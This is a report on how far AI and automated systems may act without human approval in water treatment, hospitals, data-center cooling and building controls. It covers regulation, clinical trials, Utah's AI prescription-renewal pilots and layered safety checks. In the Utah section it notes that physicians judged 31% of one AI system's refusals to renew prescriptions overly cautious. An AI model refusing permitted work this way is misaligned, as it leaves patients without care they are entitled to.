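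The speed of a change matters as well as the level of a setting. When a large pump stops abruptly, the moving water creates a pressure surge that can burst a main. A rate limit in the pump's own controller prevents this when a model or a person commands the stop, but not when the power fails. Protection against power failure requires surge tanks or similar equipment.

Chemical dosing can harm people fastest. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and too much of some treatment chemicals is poisonous. US rules require companies that treat surface water to keep at least 0.2 milligrams of disinfectant per liter in the water entering the pipes, and the level may not stay below that for more than four hours. The rules also cap chlorine at 4 milligrams per liter, but as an annual average. A model could badly overdose the water for a day without exceeding that average, so the legal cap is not a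 suitable setting for the limiter.

The size of the dosing pump can physically limit how much chlorine enters the water. A plant that treats 1,000 cubic meters an hour and aims for 2 milligrams of chlorine per liter needs 2,000 grams of chlorine an hour, or 20 liters of a solution that contains 100 grams per liter. If its pump can deliver at most 40 liters an hour, no command from a model, an operator or an intruder can push the dose above 4 milligrams per liter at that flow.

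But at night the flow might fall to 200 cubic meters an hour, and the same pump at full speed would then deliver 20 milligrams per liter. The local controller therefore has to lower the permitted pump speed as the flow falls, and an interlock has to stop the pump when the flow stops. With both protections in place, a company could reasonably let a model adjust the dose within a narrow band. Even a model that only recommends is risky without them, because an operator who accepts a daytime dosing rate at night would also overdose the water.

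## Hospitals

Much like a chlorine pump in a town's water supply, an insulin pump guided by a glucose sensor measures, calculates a dose and delivers it, and a large overdose can kill. Patients and hospitals have let such machines act for years without approving each dose. But these machines mostly follow fixed rules, while the learned models in hospitals mostly warn or recommend. US law partly explains this pattern, although it doesn't simply divide medical software into programs that advise and programs that act.

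### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's reading of the four conditions for the exemption. The software must meet all of them:

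1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a published study.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

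Software that runs an insulin pump is a device because it fails the first condition, by analyzing a stream of sensor readings, and the third, by controlling a machine instead of advising a professional. A lot of software that only advises is also a device. For example, an alarm that searches patient records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even if it only pages a nurse. FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision probably won't have time to check the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

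The type of data can also determine whether software is a device. Software that analyzes repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the readings form a pattern, whereas a single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. Software that examines five successive intervals between heartbeats is also a device, even if it only suggests follow-up testing. So is software that makes recommendations to patients or their families, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

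The exemption also depends on what the software shows the doctor. In one of FDA's examples, software qualifies because it ranks chemotherapy drugs by results in published studies, shows the doctor those studies, and identifies the ones that best match the patient. Software that ranks depression treatments in a similar way, but doesn't provide the full studies or identify the best matches, is a device. A supplier can therefore take a product out of regulation by showing doctors more of the basis for its recommendations. FDA accepts AI as a method, but expects the doctor to be able to see which variables influenced a recommendation, which is hard to show reliably for many machine-learning models.

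The fourth condition is that a doctor could check the advice, but FDA doesn't require evidence that doctors do. The experiments on clinicians' reliance on AI suggest that they check much less often than they could.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA published an earlier interpretation of the four conditions in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added restrictions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced the 2022 interpretation on January 6, 2026, and issued a slightly corrected version of the new one on January 29.

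The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls FDA's updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA didn't ask for public comment first. They quote FDA commissioner Marty Makary as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA still considers that software fails the third condition if it gives a specific treatment instruction. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception to enforcement is narrow, as FDA's examples show.

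| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts future heart and artery disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same but also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
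| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death in the months after a lung transplant, for planning | Predicts death in the hospital from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The revision does not let software act, but it makes it easier to sell software that proposes one specific action, which a doctor can accept with less thought than choosing from a list would take. The supplier also has to judge in advance that only one option will be appropriate for patients it has never seen. Because the software in the left column is still legally a device, FDA could resume enforcement without a new law.

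### How the EU classifies the same software

The EU has no comparable exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Its Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from least to most strictly controlled. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

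A separate EU provision, Rule 22, covers devices that act on the patient. It puts treatment devices in class III, the strictest class, if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the patient's care. It lists closed-loop systems as an example, so an automated insulin system falls into this class. In the US, the FDA put software that adjusts insulin automatically in class II, the middle of three, in 2019. The EU treats the closed loop itself as a reason for stricter control, while the American exemption depends more on data, urgency and explanation. The duties attached to each class differ between the EU and the US, so the higher EU class doesn't prove that European patients are safer.

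### Devices that already adjust treatment

The table describes five systems that change a patient's treatment without approval for each adjustment. All but the last are commercial products.

| System | What it measures | What it may change | How it hands back control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control-IQ, insulin | Glucose under the skin, every five minutes | Background insulin; a correction dose up to once an hour | Returns to preset rates if sensor readings stop |
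| iLet, insulin | Glucose under the skin, every five minutes | All insulin doses, after the user announces meals | Asks for fingerstick readings if the sensor stops |
| SmartCare/PS, ventilator | Breathing rate, size of breaths, exhaled carbon dioxide | Pressure that supports each breath | Tells staff when the patient seems ready to breathe alone |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV, ventilator | Blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, lung mechanics | Volume of air, oxygen, pressure | Sounds an alarm and leaves the setting to staff if a sensor fails |
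| Closed-loop propofol, experimental | Electrical activity of the brain | Dose of the anesthetic propofol | Anesthesiologist can switch to manual control |

None of the five uses a model trained on past patients to choose the treatment. Four follow fixed algorithms or written rules. The fifth, the iLet, starts from the user's body weight and keeps adjusting its dosing parameters, so it learns during use. But it adjusts only a few numbers inside an algorithm that doesn't change, which is much easier to test than a neural network that keeps training.

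The insulin systems have to allow for delay, because injected insulin works for hours and nobody can take it back out. Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. When it gives a correction, the dose is roughly

dose = 0.6 × [(predicted glucose − 110) ÷ *S* − insulin still working]

where *S* is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose, in milligrams per deciliter. Suppose the predicted value is 230, *S* is 40, and no earlier insulin is still working. The full correction would be 3 units, but the pump gives 1.8. Now suppose the sensor reads 60 too high, so the person's glucose is really heading for 170. The full 3 units would take it down to 50, which is dangerously low, whereas 1.8 units take it to 98. The factor of 0.6 makes the pump slower to correct high glucose, and in return a sensor error does less damage.

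A six-month American trial published by Brown and colleagues in 2019 compared Control-IQ with a pump and sensor without automatic dosing in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. The share of time that blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. In a 13-week trial of 326 people published in 2022, HbA1c, a three-month measure of blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group. Episodes of severe low blood sugar were somewhat more frequent with the iLet, though the difference could easily be chance.

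Most of this evidence comes from people living at home, but Bally and colleagues tested closed-loop insulin on general hospital wards in 2018, in 136 patients with type 2 diabetes. Glucose was in the target range 66% of the time with the closed loop and 42% with ordinary care. In 2023 NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments, recommended hybrid closed-loop systems for many people with type 1 diabetes. "Hybrid" means that the user still tells the system about meals, because insulin given only after glucose has risen acts too late.

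The results of automating ventilators depend on the care that automation replaces. SmartCare/PS gradually reduces support until a patient can breathe alone. In a European trial by Lellouche and colleagues (2006) with 144 patients, it cut the median time for this from five days to three. Rose and colleagues (2008) found no time saved among 102 patients in an Australian intensive care unit, perhaps because experienced nurses there already adjusted the ventilator often. In a Dutch trial by de Bie and colleagues (2020) with 220 heart-surgery patients, INTELLiVENT-ASV kept ventilation in an "optimal" range for about 30 percentage points more of the time than staff did. This result shows good control of the settings, but not that more patients survived.

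Liu and colleagues (2006) compared closed-loop control of the anesthetic propofol with manual dosing in 164 surgical patients. The automatic controller kept brain activity in the target range 89% of the time, against 70% for anesthesiologists. But an anesthesiologist also responds to bleeding, a blocked airway or a surgeon's change of plan, none of which the controller measured.

A learned model might handle more of these signals at once, but it is hard to test safely. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues trained a model on intensive-care records to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. The patients in those records had received the doses their doctors chose, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened under the model's doses.

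### Sedasys: permission without much use

Hospitals may choose not to use a machine even when a regulator allows it to act. Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing, so in the US an anesthesia professional usually gives it. Sedasys was meant to let the examining doctor and a nurse sedate patients without an anesthesia professional.

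The doctor's team set the dose. Sedasys monitored oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, heart activity and blood pressure, and tested alertness by asking the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a vibrating handset. If the patient stopped responding or breathed poorly, the machine could reduce or stop the drug, following fixed rules. Like a reactor's protection system, it could act on its own only to reduce risk.

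In a trial of 1,000 patients that Pambianco and colleagues published in 2011, those sedated with Sedasys had milder and shorter drops in blood oxygen than those given the usual sedatives. The trial didn't compare the machine with an anesthesiologist giving propofol, the service it was supposed to replace.

The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 and approved it in May 2013, for healthy adults and only where an anesthesia professional was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling the machine because of poor sales, not a safety scandal. The conditions of approval probably hurt sales, because a clinic that had to keep an anesthesia professional nearby saved less by using the machine and still needed that professional for sicker patients. Anesthesiologists, who influenced whether hospitals bought the machine, had also opposed it.

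### Warnings, triage and diagnosis

Sepsis alerts show why hospitals use many machine-learning models only to advise staff. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. If the hospital had connected the alert to an automatic antibiotic order, roughly 6,100 of the 6,900 orders would have gone to patients without sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

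The benefit of better alerts still depends on how clinicians respond. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different system, TREWS, at five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before treatment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomly assign patients to fast or slow confirmation, so part of the gap may come from less busy wards or more obvious cases.

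Imaging triage software goes slightly further. It looks for signs of a problem, such as a blocked artery in a brain scan, then alerts a specialist or moves the scan up the radiologist's list without anyone's approval. In a trial of 243 stroke patients at four Houston hospitals, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) found that such software helped doctors start removing clots about 11 minutes sooner. The radiologist still reads every scan. But moving one scan up moves others down, so a patient whose stroke the software misses may wait longer than they would have without it.

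Some machine-learning models already give a diagnosis without a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In a trial of 900 patients in primary care, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 91% of those without it. In 2022 the company Oxipit obtained European approval for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists. A false "disease" result from IDx-DR leads to an unnecessary visit to an eye doctor, and the software recommends rescreening in a year for patients who test negative. A false "normal" from ChestLink is more serious, because it is possible that no one will look at that X-ray again.

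### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI system can prescribe. Its Office of AI Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a company and supervise the result. In the office's first medical pilot, a system from Doctronic questions patients and renews their existing prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

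A state can't waive federal law, and the FDA's guidance classifies software that makes recommendations to patients as a medical device. But the agency has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of the pilot. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals soon after the system issues them. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. The pilot therefore starts with a human in the loop and ends with less oversight than a human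 on the loop would provide, because nobody watches most of the decisions as they happen.

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the objection to the first phase but not to the later phases, which were the reason for the pilot. The board is advisory, so it couldn't stop the pilot. It has since set up a working group on AI that meets with the state office.

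Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When she asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with 97% of the recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that means the system recommended about 720 renewals, the first physician questioned about 65 of them, and both physicians questioned about 22.

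The physicians worked for Doctronic, and only disagreements got a second opinion, so the 97% may include renewals that the first physician wrongly approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other. The state has also commissioned an outside evaluation.

The system turned down the other 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients some trouble, but it would change the system whose safety the first phase was measuring.

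Originally, the pilot could move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. According to Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 of its own, and the office has to approve the move. Even so, 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If none of *n* cases contains a dangerous error, the true rate is probably below

3 ÷ *n*

with about 95% confidence. For 250 cases the limit is 1.2%, so a group that passes with a perfect record could still produce up to 120 dangerous renewals in 10,000. The earlier status report, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also acknowledged that the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, and that outside testers had found potential weaknesses when they deliberately tried to mislead the system.

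Utah has approved more pilots. Legion Health and August AI also renew prescriptions, and Legion's psychiatric service excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. Nolla Health's system goes further by diagnosing mild to moderate acne from a face scan and choosing one of eight creams or gels. Physicians approve its first 100 prescriptions before they are issued and review the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. They then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the system as prescribing "without direct human oversight", which doesn't apply to the start of the pilot.

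Such a pilot can advance only if the system has at least 95% agreement with physicians and never ignored a mandatory stop. A serious injury or system failure returns it to full human review. These criteria for expanding or reducing automation are clearer than any in the cross-sector rules.

Legal responsibility is less clear. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even in the phases where the physician may never have seen it. Utah requires the companies to self-insure or buy malpractice insurance, and patients can still sue. But health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a doctor would be (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

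Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the state may grant up to two one-year extensions. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three pilots added that month could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large hospital groups, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment. So far, the pilots exclude emergency and acute care, which are most of what distinguishes a hospital from a clinic.

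### How a hospital decides

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device for a particular purpose, but a hospital decides whether to use it and what its staff may do with it. For example, many hospitals program their drug pumps with dose limits for each drug. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but a hard limit blocks the dose. In some hospitals, an order in the patient's record also fills in the pump's settings, and the nurse checks them and presses start. A hospital could let a learned model propose those settings without letting it start the pump or change the limits.

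For models that predict or warn, a common approach is to first run the model on current patients without showing staff its output, then compare that output with what happened. A committee of clinicians, data specialists and managers then decides whether staff should see it. The test needs about 100 cases of the predicted condition for a useful estimate. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month could finish in five months, but one with five a month would need about 20 months, and the supplier might replace the model before then.

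Many hospitals use predictive models without reporting that they have checked them on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, which leaves roughly a quarter of all the hospitals using models without reporting a local accuracy check. Only 44% of the hospitals using models had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to test, so patients at poorer ones may be relying on whatever the supplier measured elsewhere. In a later federal survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Both surveys covered use and evaluation, but not which models could act without approval.

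Accreditation could make local testing more common. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance recommends a formal governance structure, testing before use, continued monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems. It is voluntary and lets each hospital decide which actions need a person's approval. Inspectors can't currently fail a hospital for letting a model act, but they could ask who allowed it and what the hospital measured beforehand.

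## Data centers

Hospitals keep patient records and drug orders on computers that may be in a data center many miles away. If the data center fails and the hospital has no local copy, a nurse may be unable to look up a patient's allergies. An emergency call center that relies on the same data center to dispatch ambulances has a similar problem. Another data center might host nothing more urgent than video games, and a company that rents out space for other firms' servers may not know which kind of data center it runs. Large data centers can also endanger people who don't use them, because the power grid can become unstable when many of these centers disconnect at once.

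Staff face more direct dangers. A short circuit in high-voltage equipment can cause an explosive arc, and some fire suppression systems flood a room with carbon dioxide, which can kill anyone still inside.

Cooling is usually safer to experiment with. Servers that get too hot slow down or switch off, and an air-cooled hall typically takes minutes to overheat. A bad cooling command therefore mainly causes the owner to lose computing time, and it injures people only if they rely on a service with no backup elsewhere. This is probably one reason the best-known cases of AI control in data centers involve cooling.

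### How Google moved from advice to control

In 2016, Google and its AI lab DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to data center operators, who vetted and applied them. The system cut cooling energy by 40% in Google's tests, according to VentureBeat. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues later criticized that claim, partly for its lack of reproducibility.

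VentureBeat also reports a 15% cut in power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. The figure presumably refers only to the part of the ratio above 1. Google's ratio was already around 1.1, so a 15% cut in the ratio itself would take it below 1, which is impossible.

The operators learned from the AI's recommendations, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more machines saves energy. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). In August 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers, under the operators' supervision.

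The system repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that it has little confidence in or that would break a safety constraint, and picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.
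4. The data center's local control system checks the chosen action against its own constraints and then carries it out.

An operator working by hand might have to make 288 sets of changes a day, one every five minutes, to keep up. Google went straight from a system that recommends changes to one that makes them while people watch. An approval button would have removed the manual work but not the supervision. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said that automation let them "implement more granular actions at greater frequency, while making fewer mistakes", VentureBeat reported. If he is right, some of the savings may come from adjustments too frequent for people to make.

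Each command has to pass two checks. The cloud software compares it with a list of safety constraints that the operators wrote, and the local system then applies its own list. The second check still works if the cloud software malfunctions or someone tampers with the command on its way to the building. That check is less useful if both lists contain the same mistaken limit.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including the double check and the confidence estimate. The system continuously monitors for broken constraints and automatically switches to a "neutral state" if it finds one, using a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication. Conventional on-site rules serve as a backup. Operators can override any AI action and can leave AI control at any time, after which the on-site rules take over. Gamble and Gao don't define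 the neutral state or report how often the system has switched to it.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, accepting smaller savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### What the rise from 12% to 30% measures

Google reported that the savings grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. They are measured in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. If a plant used 0.60 kilowatts per ton before AI control, a 12% saving would lower that to 0.53 and a 30% saving to 0.42.

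The 30% is a saving in the energy needed to produce a given amount of cooling. If cooling took a tenth of a building's electricity, the whole building would save 3%. The 30% can't be compared with the 40% from 2016, which refers to total cooling energy and comes from a system with different limits.

Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growth in training data, from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. The comparison is with each plant's past performance, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment could also account for part of it. The chart starts in September, and Fuenffinger said that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water, so the season may have helped. The chart also shows a trailing twelve-month average, which at the start can't have included twelve months of AI control.

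### Trials on commercial cooling plants

A better test is to alternate the AI with the system it would replace. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test at two sites, run with the building-controls company Trane. One was a plant that chills water for several buildings on a university campus. The other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional rules alternated daily, so both faced similar weather and, over two weeks, every day of the week. The AI used about 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the complex.

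The model read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings every five minutes, including which machines to turn on. It could obey limits on its own commands with certainty, because the software simply never considered a command outside them. Limits on the results, such as how warm the water may get, were harder because they depend on a prediction. Several neural networks made that prediction, and the software kept a command only if

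average prediction + *α* × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

where *α* sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the water must stay below 9 °C, the networks predict 8.5 °C on average, and *α* is 2. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, the sum is 9.3 and the software rejects the command. If it is 0.1 °C, the sum is 8.7 and the command passes. This protects against situations in which the networks disagree, but they all learned from the same records and could agree on a wrong answer.

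Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't guarantee results would stay within the limits. They allowed small violations and adjusted the system by hand when necessary. The building's own control system also checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

The system sometimes tried commands with uncertain outcomes to learn from them, and the researchers retrained the model every day. Both practices would be hard to defend in a safety function, but they are easier to accept in a cooling plant that has separate safety checks and can go back to conventional rules.

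### AI cooling in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders still know little about how Google's system works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google might be combining a model that only predicts with a conventional optimizer. However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers. Whether the system experiments on live equipment matters more to a deployer than whether it counts as reinforcement learning.

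Meta has used AI since 2021 to decide how much air to blow into its data centers, according to its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Meta trains the model in a simulation that includes weather, server load and cooling equipment, so its early mistakes don't affect real servers. In a pilot, the model cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. Meta's *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026) states that the approach is no longer an experiment, but cites the same pilot results. Those results don't show how many sites use the model now or which changes need approval.

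Equinix rents data center space to other firms (colocation) and uses AI to make small airflow adjustments at several sites. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) calls the results promising and says the company is evaluating a wider rollout. It describes guardrails that keep the AI's "recommendations" within safe limits, but it also describes "automated optimization" that frees technicians for other work, which suggests that the AI acts by itself. Equinix has less room for error than Google in one respect, because it can't move its customers' computing out of a hall that is getting too warm.

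*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports that a model trained on past operating records saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data center.

| Site | What the AI adjusts | Reported saving | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google data centers | Cooling plant | About 30% of electricity per ton of cooling | Company's account, compared with past performance |
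| University campus | Chilled-water plant | 9% of the plant's energy | Live trial on alternating days |
| Shops, apartments and clinic | Chilled-water plant | 13% of the plant's energy | Live trial on alternating days |
| Meta pilot | Airflow | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | Company's account |
| Data center studied by Zhan and colleagues | Cooling | 14% to 21% of energy | Published study, reported second-hand |
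| Equinix sites | Airflow | "Promising" | Company's account |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They support the view that AI can cut cooling costs substantially, but they provide much less evidence about safety, because none of them measures how often a hall got too hot or an operator had to take over. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a study that addresses safety more directly. A model first learned to imitate existing control, and a separate step corrected its unsafe commands. It exceeded temperature limits far less often than a model that developers had only penalized for exceeding them, and it still saved a lot of energy.

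Liquid cooling, which is common for AI chips, leaves less time to correct problems. Suppose a rack of servers produces 100 kilowatts of heat and its cooling loop holds 50 liters of water. If the loop stops shedding heat, the water warms by almost half a degree per second and is 20 °C hotter after 42 seconds. A model that acts every five minutes would be far too slow, so a fast local controller has to keep the coolant flowing and shut down the servers if it can't.

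*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling, proposes a cautious path to deployment. Developers first train the model and build its guardrails in simulation, then test it with real control hardware. Next they run it in "shadow mode" in a working data center, where it logs its decisions without carrying them out. After that, it takes over gradually. Shadow mode can't show how the plant would have responded to the model's decisions, so the first days of real control are still a test.

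### What stays under conventional control

Power switching happens too fast for a person or a model that runs every five minutes to control. When the grid's voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) immediately supplies power from batteries or a spinning flywheel. If the outage lasts, diesel generators start and carry the load. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, which draws on discussions with data center owners, describes equipment that follows the vendor's settings and thresholds chosen by the owner. This is good evidence that conventional automation handles the transfer at those sites, but it doesn't prove that every owner forbids AI from controlling it. Emerald AI's demand-reduction software, for example, can use batteries and backup generators.

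The evidence on fire suppression is weaker because it comes from how engineers usually build these systems, not from published policies on AI. In a typical gas system, a dedicated control panel waits until two detectors have detected a fire, then sounds an alarm and counts down so that people can leave before it releases the gas. The panel must also be able to override an airflow model and stop the fans, because fresh air can feed the fire and dilute the gas. The European Commission's draft example of an AI system that controls fire alarms shows that regulators don't assume AI will always be kept out of this area.

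The limit on AI control is firmest for maintenance isolation, which means disconnecting equipment so that people can work on it safely. US workplace safety rules require a lock or tag on the disconnected circuit and a test to confirm that it is dead. They don't allow a push button or an interlock to be the only means of disconnection. So an AI model's command to open a breaker can't count as isolation by itself, however reliable the model is. The model could still draft the list of breakers to open. If it listed the wrong one, the electrician's test should reveal the mistake before anyone touched a live circuit.

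### NERC's alert on computing loads

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about data centers and other large computing loads. It was only the third such alert NERC had issued, according to its *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some events more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load disconnected within seconds, faster than grid operators can respond. A sudden loss of load raises voltage and frequency, which can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

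The published investigations trace these disconnections to conventional protection, and none identifies an AI system as a cause. AI still adds to the risk indirectly, because demand for AI computing is a major reason these loads are growing.

NERC's review of an event on July 10, 2024 explains how a disconnection can happen. A failed lightning arrestor caused a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic controls disconnected the line and then repeatedly tried to put it back into service, as they should when a fault may be temporary. This fault was permanent, so the line faulted six times in 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time. Many nearby data centers had a protection scheme that counted voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, it switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand.

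The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. Each automatic system did what its owner intended, but nobody had planned for the combination. NERC's timings suggest that the data centers would have disconnected about five seconds later if the scheme had required four dips in a minute, and that the scheme would not have triggered if it had required five.

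A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure on another line in northern Virginia. Nearly 3,000 megawatts of data center load moved to backup power, according to PJM, which runs the grid there. This raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 more megawatts of load to leave the grid. Demand across PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or 3.8%. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, under NERC's 30-minute limit. The utility, Dominion Energy, said the data centers' own control systems had disconnected them, as McLaughlin reported for Reuters. PJM's preliminary view is that the settings were too sensitive and the data centers should have stayed connected.

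Switching to backup power is the cautious choice for a single data center but endangers the grid when dozens do it at once. PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030. If the same proportion disconnected then as in July 2026, demand on the grid would fall by roughly 15,000 megawatts.

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a nonbinding alert, asks utilities and grid operators to take seven steps, such as collecting data centers' protection settings and testing new sites before they open. They had to report on their progress by August 3 but face no penalty for skipping the steps. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC is developing binding standards for loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The first set won't specify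 which voltage dips a data center must stay connected through. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027.

In November, PJM asked federal regulators to approve its own ride-through rules, which would take effect on January 16, 2027, and give existing data centers a year to comply (PJM 2026).

These measures could restrict AI control, although they don't mention it. The alert advises grid planners to treat changes to a data center's electrical settings as a possible reason to study the grid again. If an owner let a learned model keep adjusting those settings, each study could be out of date before the planners finished it.

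## Building operators

Building and fire codes partly determine what AI may control in a building, whatever software the owner chooses. Owners mostly decide how to run ordinary heating and cooling, and this is where AI models operate equipment. Once a detector senses smoke, a separate system with fixed rules takes over the fans, doors and elevators.

### Two systems that share fans

A large building's management system runs heating, cooling and ventilation, and often lighting and door access. The fire alarm and smoke control system has its own detectors and control panel. It sounds the alarm and uses fans and dampers (movable flaps in the ducts) to keep smoke out of escape routes.

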